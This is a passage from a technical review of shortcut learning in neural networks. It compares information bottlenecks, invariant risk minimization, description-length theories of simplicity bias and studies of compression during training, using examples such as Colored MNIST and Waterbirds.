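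Deng and Jia allow only linear encoders, which can rescale and add features but can't extract a sign. Keeping the intended feature therefore means keeping all six of its values, which takes 2.58 bits, while the shortcut takes 1 bit in each environment. Minimising entropy selects the shortcut, and the test error is 100%. An encoder that could output the sign of the intended feature would need only 1 bit for it, so the two features would tie again. The extra 1.58 bits encode variation within each class that the linear encoder can't discard. Cows also vary widely in age, pose and angle, so a network that hasn't yet learned to ignore this variation may need fewer bits to encode grass than cows.

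Arjovsky and colleagues also point out that spurious correlations are often simpler to detect than the intended phenomenon, so any pressure towards low-capacity solutions can favour them. They therefore argue for looking at something other than simplicity. Their point is about small models, which makes it more relevant to description length than to the bottleneck.

### Invariant risk minimization

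Their alternative, invariant risk minimization, relies on the fact that the link between shortcut and label often varies between environments. Ordinary training pools all the data and discards this variation. Arjovsky and colleagues keep the environments separate and look for a representation Φ for which the same last stage w is optimal in all of them. Formally, they minimise the sum of the losses R_e(w∘Φ) over the training environments e, subject to w minimising R_e(w∘Φ) in every e.

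In Colored MNIST, this condition excludes colour. The best last stage that uses only colour gives its predicted label a probability of 80% in the first training environment and 90% in the second, so no single last stage is best in both. With shape, the best probability is 75% in both. This works only if the loss scores probabilities. If it only counted errors, colour would also meet the condition, because "red means 1" is the best rule based on colour in both environments.

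The exact problem is hard to solve, since checking the condition means training a separate last stage for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, fixes the last stage as multiplication by w = 1 and minimises the sum over environments of

R_e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w R_e(w·Φ)‖², with the gradient taken at w = 1

The penalty measures how much the loss in an environment would change if all the network's outputs were scaled slightly up or down. A network that relies on colour with the pooled confidence of 85% is overconfident in the first environment, where smaller outputs would reduce the loss, and underconfident in the second, where larger ones would. Both gradients are non-zero, so the penalty is positive. It is zero for a network that relies on shape with 75% confidence.

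On Colored MNIST, Arjovsky and colleagues' network scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% at test, while a network trained the ordinary way scored 87.4% and 17.1%. A rule based on shape can score at most 75%, so their network achieved a large part of what was possible.

However, invariance does not help with the cow problem when the labels are exact. A classifier that uses both the animal and the ground gives the right answer in every training environment, so it satisfies the invariance condition as well as one that uses only the animal. Ahuja and colleagues point out that even unlimited environments of this kind would not distinguish the two.

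Invariance and compression therefore remove different shortcuts, and a problem can contain both kinds. In an example from Ahuja and colleagues, the label and one shortcut are each a noisy copy of the intended feature, and a second shortcut is a noisy copy of the label. Invariance excludes the shortcut copied from the label, and compression then excludes the one copied from the intended feature. Their combined method selects the lowest-entropy representation among those that predict well enough and satisfy the invariance condition.

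### What Ahuja and colleagues proved

Ahuja and colleagues' theorems concern linear models, and the input is an invertible linear mixture of intended and shortcut features. In the classification problems, the label is determined by which side of a fixed plane the intended features lie on, then flipped with probability q < 1/2, independently of all the features. They call such intended features "fully informative" because the rest of the input adds nothing about the label once you know them. In Colored MNIST, the intended features are only partially informative. New environments can change the distributions of both kinds of feature, and a method succeeds if its error is at most q in every environment.

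Theorem 2 shows that no deterministic method can guarantee success if the intended features are bounded in training and leave a gap on either side of the plane. A slightly tilted plane would fit the training data equally well, and a new environment can contain points between the two planes. An example would be an animal partway between a cow and a camel, which the training photographs give no basis for classifying.

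To rule this out, the later theorems assume "support overlap" for the intended features, meaning that every value they take in new environments occurred somewhere in training, though the proportions can change. Deng and Jia argue that a weaker assumption is enough, namely that every linear classifier that is optimal for the intended features in training remains optimal for them in the new environment.

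Theorem 3 shows when compression is unnecessary. If every combination of intended features and shortcuts in the new environments also occurred in training, ordinary training and invariant risk minimization both succeed, even if the classifier uses the shortcuts. But both methods fail if the shortcuts can take new values, as in the example of the cow on very pale ground.

Theorem 4 has one part for each kind of intended feature:

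- **Fully informative features.** Keep the assumptions about the intended features, and suppose that in training the shortcuts are a linear function of them plus bounded, continuous noise with mean zero. Then minimising entropy succeeds, with or without the invariance condition, while ordinary training and invariance alone fail. Any weight on a shortcut would add its noise to the output and raise the entropy.
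- **Partially informative features.** This part is about predicting a number. The target is a linear function of the intended features plus noise, and the shortcuts are correlated with that noise. If there are more than 2d training environments, where d is the number of inputs, and they are varied enough, then invariance succeeds with or without compression. Compression alone fails, and so does ordinary training.

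Ahuja and colleagues recommend using both constraints because, in practice, nobody knows which kind of intended feature a dataset has. Their recommendation assumes that the shortcut is noisy. In Deng and Jia's six-value example, the features are fully informative when the labels are exact, yet both constraints together still select the shortcut. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the shortcut in the example is an exact function of the label within each environment, so the bottleneck has no noise to remove.

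Deng and Jia give a second example, which relies on the combined method adding up the entropy within each environment. The shortcut is always −2 in the first training environment and always 2 in the second, and it matches the label in both. Because it never varies within an environment, its entropy there is zero, and no other feature can have lower entropy. The method therefore selects the shortcut and gets half the labels wrong at test. Separating the data into environments was meant to expose the shortcut, but here it reduces the shortcut's measured entropy to zero. Their fix adds counterfactual supervision, which is extra information about what happens when a feature changes.

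### Accuracy in practice

Entropy is difficult to minimise directly, so Ahuja and colleagues minimise variance instead. Among all continuous variables with the same variance, a Gaussian has the highest entropy, so an upper limit on the variance also puts an upper limit on the entropy. Their formula penalises the variance of the network's output, but for the Colored MNIST experiments they moved the penalty to the layer just before the output, where it worked much better. Variance is a loose substitute for information, because dividing every value in a layer by ten reduces its variance a hundredfold but loses no information unless the layer has noise.

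Their clearest confirmation of Theorem 4 comes from an artificial linear version of the cow problem. With three training environments, ordinary training had a test error of 42% and the invariance penalty alone had 45%, while the bottleneck had an error of about zero with or without the invariance penalty. With six environments, the bottleneck alone had an error of 2%, but adding the invariance penalty raised it to 43%. Since the theorem covers both methods, this failure presumably comes from the approximate penalties or how they were tuned.

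They also tested the methods on four image datasets. The first was the original Colored MNIST. The second was a variant with exact labels, based on a dataset from *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), where the task is to name the digit and each of the ten digits has its own colour. Every image in one training environment has its digit's colour, as do about 90% in the other, and the test colours are random. The third was Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from fixed cameras, with one location held out for testing. The fourth used objects from the COCO image collection on coloured backgrounds, with new colours at test.

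| Test accuracy | Ordinary training | Bottleneck only | Invariance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, exact labels | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Colored MNIST, original | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |

Ahuja and colleagues expect fully informative features in every dataset except the original Colored MNIST, and the bottleneck improved on ordinary training in all three of the others. The improvement on exact-label Colored MNIST is much larger than the variation between runs, but the shortcut still keeps accuracy far below the 99% scored by a network trained on images whose colours were unrelated to the digits. The Terra Incognita result is weaker evidence because it comes from three runs at a single held-out location, and ordinary training varied by 4.4 points between runs.

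On the original Colored MNIST, the bottleneck alone scored 50.2%, compared with 16.8% for ordinary training, even though the theory gives no reason for it to work there. The most likely explanation seems to be that the penalty was strong enough to remove nearly all the information about the image, leaving a network that gives the same answer for every image. Because the task has two classes, such a network would score about 50%.

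The tuning made this outcome more likely. Ahuja and colleagues chose the penalty strengths for the original Colored MNIST using images from the test distribution, as Arjovsky and colleagues had. On those images, a network that has learned nothing beats one that has learned colour. When they used images from the training distribution instead, all four methods scored between 16% and 19% at test. The invariance methods were among them, so their 67% also depended on tuning with examples of the shift. Colour improves accuracy on images from the training distribution, so selecting for that accuracy favours a penalty too weak to remove colour. On the exact-label variant, the choice of tuning images made almost no difference.

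### Features that are invariant only in training

With few environments, a shortcut can satisfy the invariance condition by luck. Roughly speaking, in linear problems each additional environment exposes one more shortcut, so if shortcuts outnumber environments, some combination of them may look invariant. Li, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, call these features "pseudo-invariant" and propose compression as the remedy. Their objective is to maximise

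I(Z;Y) − λ I(Y;D|Z) − β I(X;Z)

where D is the environment an example came from. The middle term is zero if knowing the environment doesn't help to predict the label from Z. To estimate it, they train one predictor that sees only Z and another that also sees the environment, and penalise the difference between their losses. For the compression term they use the variational bound of Alemi and colleagues.

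Li and colleagues argue that using a pseudo-invariant feature as well as the intended one can only increase I(X;Z), so minimising I(X;Z) should remove the pseudo-invariant feature. The same reasoning worked for the animal and the ground, and it has the same limit, because it compares the intended feature only with the two features together. If the pseudo-invariant feature can replace the intended one, using it alone may give a lower I(X;Z) than using the intended feature alone. Li and colleagues exclude this possibility in their worked example by assuming that the pseudo-invariant feature alone can't minimise the training loss, but in Deng and Jia's examples it can.

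On Colored MNIST with exact labels, their method scored 74.2% (standard deviation 4.8 points). It scored 69.5% without the invariance term and 66.9% without compression, so both terms may help. Comparisons with earlier methods are harder to trust. In their table, ordinary training scores 11.2% on this dataset and the bottleneck alone scores 58.5%, whereas Ahuja and colleagues reported 60.3% and 71.8% for the same two methods. Differences this large suggest that implementation details affect scores more than the choice among the best methods does.

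Li and colleagues also tested their method on DomainBed, a standard collection of seven datasets for testing networks on unseen environments. It averaged 64.9% accuracy, compared with 63.2% for ordinary training and 64.0% for the best alternative. On the original Colored MNIST, it scored 39.9% and ordinary training scored 36.7%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. They acknowledge that no method has a clear advantage on the two small MNIST datasets.

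Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features*, combine invariance with a penalty on H(Z|Y), the entropy of the representation once the label is known. When Z is a fixed function of the input, this equals I(X;Z|Y), the superfluous information that Fischer's conditional bottleneck penalizes. They prove that the right limit on H(Z|Y) recovers the intended feature exactly. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that the intended feature varies less within classes than the shortcut does (H(intended|Y) < H(shortcut|Y)).

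The result depends on that assumption, because if the inequality were reversed, the same proof would show that the bottleneck keeps the shortcut. In the original Colored MNIST, where shape and colour are one-bit features, shape has h(0.75) = 0.81 bits of entropy given the label and colour has h(0.85) = 0.61, so the inequality fails. With exact labels, the identity of the digit has no entropy given the label while colour has some, so the inequality holds. The results agree with this. Nguyen and colleagues' method scored 85.7% with exact labels, well above the 71.8% of Ahuja and colleagues' methods, but only 17.5% on the original version. Nguyen and colleagues tuned on training data, and every method they compared failed on the original version, so the low score isn't specific to their method.

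The invariance penalty in these methods has weaknesses too. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that IRMv1 can fail even on a version of Colored MNIST reduced to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. It essentially reproduced the failure with neural networks trained on the images. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that such criticisms apply to their combined objective, which contains the same penalty.

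*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) compared several approximations of invariant risk minimization by their calibration, or how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy. A network that has found an invariant feature should have the same calibration in every environment. The version with a bottleneck was the most consistent by this measure, which is some evidence that compression helps achieve invariance. It's weaker evidence that the network has kept the intended feature, because if two labels are equally common, a network that ignored its input and always answered "50%" would be perfectly calibrated everywhere. On the original Colored MNIST, Yoshida and Naganuma found that higher test accuracy came with lower training accuracy. A network that stops using colour will inevitably lose training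 accuracy, since colour is the better predictor in training. They also note that no approximation of invariant risk minimization, with or without a bottleneck, has generally outperformed well-tuned ordinary training in new environments.

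## Which features does ordinary training choose?

Most developers train networks without a bottleneck or an invariance penalty. Some researchers have argued that ordinary training compresses the representation anyway. Others think it favours models with short descriptions, which is the other sense of compression. The evidence for the second view is stronger. Whether this preference leads to a shortcut or to the intended feature can depend on the amount of training data.

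### The disputed compression phase

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, tracked how much information each layer of some small networks held about the input, I(X;Z), and the label, I(Z;Y), during training. Each input was a string of 12 binary digits, so there were only 4,096 possible inputs. In a short first phase, the layers gained information about the label. In a much longer second phase, they lost information about the input while the training error stayed low, although the training objective did not reward discarding it.

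Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the loss of information about the input to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient for each weight update from a small random batch of examples. Once the error is small, the noise in these estimates outweighs the gradient itself, and the weights drift at random among settings that predict the training labels about equally well. They argued that this drift removes this information, and that the resulting compression is largely why deep networks do not overfit.

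To estimate the information in a layer, they divided each neuron's output, which ranged from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins. They counted two inputs as the same if each neuron's output fell in the same bin for both. As Westphal and colleagues recount, Saxe and colleagues later found that the result depended on the activation function, which converts a neuron's total input into its output. The original networks used tanh, which flattens out near −1 and 1. As the weights grow during training, more outputs land in the outermost bins, so the estimate falls. The more common ReLU function outputs zero for negative totals and leaves positive totals unchanged. Networks with ReLU showed no compression phase but still generalized well. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) adds that similar compression can occur when each update uses the whole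 training set, which removes the random noise that was supposed to cause it.

In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) raised a more basic objection. In an ordinary network, Z is a deterministic function of X, and a neuron's output is a real number that can record the input in arbitrarily fine detail. If the inputs vary continuously, I(X;Z) is infinite. If there are finitely many inputs and the activation function is strictly increasing, like tanh, two different inputs almost never produce the same outputs. I(X;Z) then equals the entropy of the input throughout training, which is 12 bits for 4,096 equally likely inputs. When Goldfeld and colleagues made the bins small enough, the estimates for the original network approached this constant, so the fall in the original plots was an artefact of the bins.

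Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to each neuron, which makes I(X;Z) finite and lets it change during training. On MNIST, small amounts of noise barely affected accuracy. In some of these noisy networks, I(X;Z) fell because the representations of inputs from the same class moved closer together until the noise made them hard to tell apart. The same clustering occurs in networks without noise, and binning had been measuring it. But any feature that predicts the class can produce such clusters. If all the cows in a training set stand on grass, a network that uses only the ground to classify them will put them in one tight cluster.

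Later studies of the compression phase disagreed. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Gabrié and colleagues found that ReLU networks can compress if the task contains irrelevant as well as relevant information. *The learning phases in NN* (2022) cites a review in which Geiger concluded that compression was more likely to be absent.

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, using networks whose measured neurons output only 0 or 1. The information in such a layer is finite and equals the entropy of its pattern of zeros and ones. Even so, 10,000 test images are enough to measure only about ten neurons reliably. In a much wider layer, nearly every image has its own pattern, so the estimate stays near log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, whatever the true value. Some earlier studies had measured layers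 far too wide for their data.

Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 small networks on four datasets and concentrated on narrow layers. In a large majority of experiments, the information in a layer ended at least 25% below its peak. In one kind of MNIST network it ended just above 3.3 bits, which suggests roughly one pattern for each of the ten digits. So a form of compression seems common, at least in small binary networks.

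Compression did not reliably improve accuracy. Across 19 combinations of dataset, network design and layer, more compressed layers went with significantly higher accuracy in four and significantly lower accuracy in twelve. A layer can lose bits by discarding irrelevant detail, but also by failing to learn what is relevant. Accuracy was measured on new images from the same source as the training set, so these results don't show whether the networks used shortcuts.

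Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022) tested for shortcuts in *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*. They studied idealised, infinitely wide networks, which allow an upper bound on I(X;Z) to be computed. The task was to sort MNIST digits into odd and even, and every even digit in the training set had a small white patch in one corner. During training, the bound rose and then fell sharply. After it began to fall, the network's error on images without patches increased. The fall was smaller when only some of the even digits had patches.

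They found a similar pattern in photographs of faces, selected so that everyone tagged "male" had black hair and everyone tagged "female" had blonde hair. I(X;Z) ended lower than when they trained on photographs without this correlation. In these experiments, more compression indicated a shortcut. The explanation may be the same as in Deng and Jia's six-value example. The patch looks the same in every image while handwriting varies, so a network that relies on it has less variation to carry into Z.

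### Simplicity bias as a cost in bits

Networks tend to rely on features that are easy to learn, which researchers call simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020), an influential early study, introduced images that pair an easy feature, such as whether a handwritten digit is 0 or 1, with a harder one, such as whether a photograph shows a car or a truck. According to *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024), the study measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight segments needed to separate the classes perfectly. This measure can rank features by difficulty, but it doesn't determine how much better a harder feature must predict the label to be worth learning.

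Marty and colleagues address this by expressing difficulty and accuracy in the same unit, bits. They model training as a search for the cheapest way to send the training labels, model and corrections included. For N training examples, the expected cost of a model p is

L(p) + N × (H + D(p))

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model. H is the uncertainty that remains in each label even with the best possible prediction, and D(p) is the excess loss, the additional bits per label that p costs because its predictions are worse than that. H is the same for every model, so the preferred model is the one with the lowest L(p) + N × D(p). The description is paid for once, but the excess loss is paid for on every example. A short description therefore matters most when N is small, and accurate prediction matters most when N is large.

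Suppose staff at several wildlife parks label photographs "cow" or "camel". At some parks they label unclear photographs "cow", and at others "camel", so knowing the park helps to predict the label. Of three available models, one uses only the ground, one uses only the animal, and one uses both the animal and the park, which it identifies from fences and buildings. The description lengths and excess losses in this table are invented.

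| Model | Description length | Excess loss per label | Cost at N = 1,000 | Cost at N = 20,000 | Cost at N = 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | 100 bits | 0.3 bits | 400 | 6,100 | 60,100 |
| Animal | 1,000 bits | 0.1 bits | 1,100 | 3,000 | 21,000 |
| Animal and park | 10,000 bits | 0 bits | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The animal model takes 900 more bits to describe than the ground model but saves 0.2 bits per label, so its total description is shorter once N exceeds 900/0.2 = 4,500 photographs. Adding the parks takes another 9,000 bits and saves another 0.1 bits per label, which shortens the total once N exceeds 90,000. The model with the shortest total therefore relies on the grass below 4,500 photographs, on the intended feature alone from 4,500 to 90,000, and partly on the fences above 90,000. In that last range, its predictions may go wrong at a park that wasn't in the training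 photographs.

This window has a lower limit because the shortcut is simple, and an upper limit because the intended feature doesn't capture everything that predicts the training labels. If the labels always matched the animal, the park would add no further information about them and there would be no upper limit. This is Ahuja and colleagues' distinction between fully and partially informative features, extended to account for the amount of data.

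The window can also be empty. In this example, all three models would total 10,000 bits at N = 33,000 if the animal model took 6,700 bits to describe. If it took more, it would never have the lowest total, and the preferred model would switch straight from the ground model to the one that uses the animal and park together. Making the shortcut less reliable widens the window. If the ground model's excess loss rose to 0.5 bits, the animal model would be preferred from 2,250 photographs instead of 4,500. Marty and colleagues suggest that more varied training environments can have this effect.

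They also draw a more surprising conclusion, that limiting the amount of training data can sometimes make a model more robust. This follows from the upper limit, but it would be hard to use in practice, because developers would need to know that they were near the upper limit and not the lower one. (Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining makes complex features cheaper, so that they win with less data.)

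### Measuring the description length of a network

A network's shortest description is much shorter than a full list of its weights, and no general procedure can compute its length. Marty and colleagues estimate that length with prequential coding. As in the earlier example, one person sends the labels to another who already has the images, but now both start with the same untrained network. The sender transmits one label at a time, and after each one both people train the network on all the labels sent so far and use it to predict the next. The more probability the network gives the correct label, the fewer bits that label takes to send, down to almost none. The sender never has to transmit the weights, because the receiver can reproduce the training.

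The total cost includes some bits that even the finished network would need, because its predictions aren't perfect. Marty and colleagues subtract these, and what remains is their estimate of the finished network's description length:

L(p_N) ≈ Σ [loss of p_i on label i − loss of p_N on label i]

Here p_i is the network trained on the labels before label i, and p_N is the finished network. For example, suppose a network can only guess the first 100 labels, which take 1 bit each to encode, and then predicts all the others perfectly. Its description length is 100 bits. Retraining after every label would take far too long, so the network is retrained only at exponentially increasing dataset sizes.

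By this measure, a model is simple if the network can learn it from few examples. The theory therefore explains less than it might seem to, since it takes as given that colour, say, is easier to learn than shape. It still makes a prediction that could be wrong. Marty and colleagues measured the description length of each feature on data where they had shuffled all the others, then predicted which feature a network would use when all the features were available.

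### The test with shape, colour and watermarks

Their benchmark is a variant of Colored MNIST in which the task is again to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. In one of its two environments, label 0 is green and label 1 is red, and in the other the colours are reversed. Some images also have a watermark, a pattern of black and white pixels in the rightmost column. Each environment has its own set of watermarks, so a network that memorises them can identify which colour scheme applies and predict the label from the colour.

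One experiment had no watermarks, the digit always gave the correct label, and 75% of the images came from one environment. Colour alone was therefore right 75% of the time, which leaves an excess loss of about 0.81 bits per label. The theory predicts that networks use colour when they have few examples and switch to the digit once it has saved more bits than its longer description adds.

In another experiment, the environments were the same size, so colour alone was useless. The digit matched the label 85% of the time, so relying on it alone gave an excess loss of about 0.61 bits. Watermark and colour together gave the label exactly, but using them meant memorising 100 patterns. Here the theory predicts that networks rely on the digit when they have a moderate amount of data and switch to the watermarks when they have a lot.

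Marty and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on datasets of many sizes. They measured how much a network relied on each feature by shuffling that feature across the test images and recording how much accuracy fell. Both predictions were right. In the second experiment, reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate dataset sizes and then declined as the datasets grew.

They then varied the reliability of the features and the number of watermarks, and compared the dataset size at which the theory predicted a switch with the size at which it happened. The correlation between the two was 0.976. The predicted and observed sizes were also close, which a high correlation alone doesn't guarantee, because it could be just as high if every prediction were half the true value.

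This is good evidence that networks of this kind trade off simplicity against accuracy much as the theory predicts. Marty and colleagues acknowledge some limits. Their candidate models each use a separate set of features, some of which predict the label perfectly, while real tasks usually have many partly predictive features that interact. The theory also predicts abrupt switches between features, but the networks switched gradually and used a mixture near the switching point. The researchers used small networks and simple images because every point on a prequential curve requires training a network from scratch.

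### How an easy feature holds back a harder one

The description-length theory predicts which feature a network will use, but doesn't explain how training selects it. Part of the explanation is gradient starvation, an effect described in a 2021 paper by Pezeshki and colleagues. With the usual loss function, each example's influence on the weights is proportional to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. An example that the network gets right with 99% confidence has only a fiftieth of the influence of one on which it is undecided. If the network can already classify most cow photographs confidently from the grass, those photographs do little more to make it learn the shape of a cow.

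LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that an effect like this can stop a network from learning the intended feature. Each example in their problem has d inputs, each −1 or 1. The label depends on whether the first two inputs differ, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) rule. Neither input is useful without the other. The third input is the shortcut, which matches the label in all but a fraction λ of examples. The remaining inputs are noise.

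They analysed a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, trained by SGD on fresh examples at every step. Early in training, the weights on both features grow exponentially, but the shortcut's weights become larger first because a constant term in their growth equation is about √d times the corresponding term for XOR, ignoring logarithms. The network soon bases nearly all its predictions on the shortcut.

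For most of the remaining training, the shortcut's weight keeps growing, but more slowly. The network becomes very confident about the examples where the shortcut is right, so those examples contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and the weight on XOR barely grows. The theorem covers a training run long enough that the network would have learned XOR without the shortcut. As d increases, accuracy at the end of the run approaches 100% where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% where it doesn't.

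The proof requires an extreme correlation, because λ has to shrink towards zero as d grows. When LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated networks with 100 inputs and a large enough fixed λ, the networks did eventually learn XOR. A simplified calculation for a single neuron shows why the share of exceptions matters. The shortcut's weight stops growing when the network's confidence matches the shortcut's reliability. Each ordinary example then pulls with strength λ and each exception with strength 1 − λ, so the average pull is 2λ(1 − λ), compared with 1/2 at the start of training. From that point, XOR grows at the rate

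2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ)

This is 0.40 when 10% of the examples are exceptions, 0.09 when 1% are, and 0.014 when 0.1% are. By this calculation, adding a few more examples of cows on sand could considerably speed up learning of the intended feature.

The XOR problem also shows why Marty and colleagues had to measure description length relative to a particular network. In a language designed for this problem, naming one of 100 inputs takes about 7 bits and naming a pair takes about 12. If the shortcut is wrong 1% of the time, encoding each label takes another 0.08 bits, so an ideal compressor using that language would switch to XOR after about 70 examples. In the simulations, some neurons began to learn XOR only around step 500, with 5,000 new examples per step. The network switches this late because XOR is hard for this kind of network to learn, although it is simple to write down.

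Qiu and colleagues ran experiments with a wider range of features. They gave small networks two features computed from separate groups of binary inputs: an intended feature that always matched the label and a simpler shortcut that usually did. The shortcut slowed learning of the intended feature even when the two were almost equally complex, and simpler or more reliable shortcuts slowed it more. But with unlimited data, the networks eventually learned the intended feature perfectly, even when the shortcut matched the label 99% of the time. This agrees with Marty and colleagues' theory, because the intended feature had no excess loss. With limited data, the delay led to worse performance.

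Qiu and colleagues also found that separate groups of neurons learned the shortcut and the intended feature, and that the network kept the shortcut after learning the intended feature. For one family of features, which networks learn in stages, the network learned parts of both at the same time. Some methods for removing shortcuts assume that a network learns the shortcut first, and these methods can fail completely on such features.

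### Does the noise in SGD help?

Li and colleagues use evolutionary game theory to suggest that the random noise in SGD favours the intended feature. They treat each training example as a player with two strategies: updating the part of the network that computes the intended feature, or updating the part that computes the shortcut. The payoff is how much the update reduces that example's own loss. Strategies with higher payoffs spread to more examples, and occasionally an example switches strategy at random.

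The shortcut starts with an advantage because networks first learn the features that account for the most variation in the raw data. In a version of Colored MNIST where colour matched the label 90% of the time, colour accounted for 25% of the variation in pixel values, and the difference between the two groups of digits accounted for 17%. Once the network has partly learned the shortcut, the intended feature may help most if every example supports it, but the shortcut does better when the examples are evenly split.

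If each update uses the whole training set, a few examples that switch to the intended feature do worse than the rest, so the switch doesn't spread. Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, all the examples end up pulling towards the shortcut. With small random batches, examples that have switched sometimes land in the same batch, where they do better than the others. Li and colleagues prove that in this case, with enough examples, all of them end up pulling towards the intended feature.

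This appears to contradict LaBonte and Muthukumar, who proved that SGD can leave a network dependent on the shortcut. But their proof uses batches so large that the random noise is negligible, which is closer to training on the whole dataset at once. Li and colleagues also assume that the network already has a separate part that computes the intended feature, whereas in the XOR proof that part never develops, so Li and colleagues' result is about which of two existing features the network comes to rely on. It also depends on a simplified model of how examples influence training.

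Their experiments give the idea modest support. On Colored MNIST with a little added noise, they trained one network on the whole dataset at each step and another on batches of 128. Both fitted the training set perfectly. Grouped by how they influenced the weights, the images separated mainly by colour in the first network and mainly by digit group in the second. On new images from the same source, the networks scored 97.1% and 98.1%. If colour matched the label in 90% of those images, the networks must have correctly classified at least 71% and 81% of the images where it didn't match. Both had therefore mostly learned to use the digits, and the smaller batches improved accuracy only slightly.

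## Does a network that uses a shortcut still contain the intended feature?

A network that labels cows by the grass may represent nothing about the animal, or it may represent both the animal and the grass but rely on the grass in its last stage. Accuracy on shifted images can't distinguish these cases, because both networks give the same answers. If training compressed the representation down to the network's own answer, information about the animal would always be missing. Checking for that information therefore also tests whether ordinary training makes representations minimal.

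### An early test with invertible networks

An ordinary network discards detail layer by layer, so it is hard to tell what it has lost. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, avoided this problem with an invertible network. Its output has as many numbers as the input image, and the image can be reconstructed exactly from them. A small fraction of these numbers, ten for MNIST and 1,000 for ImageNet, are the logits, which the network converts into a probability for each class. The other numbers don't affect the classification. On ImageNet, this network made about as many errors (29.5%) as an ordinary 18-layer network (30.4%).

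The network can also run backwards, so the researchers combined the logits from one photograph with the ignored numbers from another and computed the image that would produce both. The image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 probabilities as the first. They got nearly the same effect with an ordinary 152-layer network by adjusting one image until its logits matched those of another.

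Jacobsen and colleagues trace this to cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the correct label a low probability. Call the logits Z_s and the ignored numbers Z_n. Together they hold everything the image says about the label, so the chain rule gives

I(X;Y) = I(Z_s;Y) + I(Z_n;Y|Z_s)

Training with cross-entropy increases only the first term on the right. Once the logits predict the label, the loss is close to zero, whether they rely on one predictive feature or on all of them. On MNIST, a separate classifier trained on the ignored numbers alone got 0.34% of test digits wrong, compared with 0.39% for the logits. The ignored numbers therefore also contained enough information to identify nearly every digit.

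Their remedy, independence cross-entropy, adds a second classifier that is trained to predict the label from Z_n. The main network learns to predict the label from Z_s and to make the second classifier fail. Another term encourages Z_s and Z_n to be independent. The aim is to force everything that predicts the label into the logits.

They tested the new loss on shiftMNIST, which adds a perfect shortcut to the training digits. In one version, the position of a single pixel on the left edge identifies the digit, and the test images lack this pixel. In the other, each digit has its own type of background texture, and the test images have random textures.

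| Network and loss | Pixel: training error | Pixel: error after the shift | Texture: training error | Texture: error after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet, cross-entropy | 0% | 73.8% | 0% | 87.8% |
| Invertible, cross-entropy | 0% | 57.1% | 0.2% | 73.7% |
| Invertible, independence cross-entropy | 0.02% | 34.7% | 0.5% | 60.0% |

Guessing would give an error of 90%, so the ResNet was barely using the digits in the texture version. The paper's headline improvement of up to 38 percentage points compares the new method with the ResNet. When both networks were invertible, the new loss reduced the error by 22 points in the pixel version and 14 in the texture version.

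One reason for the remaining errors may be that the new loss didn't remove all information about the digit from the ignored numbers. On plain MNIST, a classifier trained on these numbers after the new loss was applied got only 27.7% of digits wrong. By Fano's inequality, which converts an error rate into a minimum amount of information, the numbers still held at least 1.6 of the 3.3 bits needed to identify the digit.

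The theory also has a gap, because a network can minimise the loss perfectly and still violate the theory's assumptions. Jacobsen and colleagues prove that if Z_n carries no information about the label in training, the logits Z_s will hold everything that the shifted images reveal about it. They assume that the shift doesn't make Z_n informative, and that Z_s gives no more information about the label in combination with Z_n than it does alone. Suppose there are only two digits, and a network puts the shortcut in Z_s and uses Z_n to record whether the shortcut matches the digit. The two always match in training, so Z_n is constant and the opponent can't learn anything from it. When the shortcut becomes random, Z_s alone carries no information about the digit, but Z_s and Z_n together reveal it.

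An invertible network can't lose the intended feature, so finding it among the ignored numbers says little about ordinary networks, which can.

### Retraining the last layer

In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) looked for the intended feature in the last hidden layer of ordinary networks. Their main dataset was Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues made in 2019 by pasting pictures of birds onto photographs of land or water. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and 1,057 show waterbirds on water, but only 184 show landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The usual score is worst-group accuracy, which is a network's lowest accuracy on any of these four groups.

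They further trained a 50-layer network, already trained on ImageNet, on versions of Waterbirds that differed in how often the background matched the bird. They then tested it on ordinary test images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images where the background matches the bird | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
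| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

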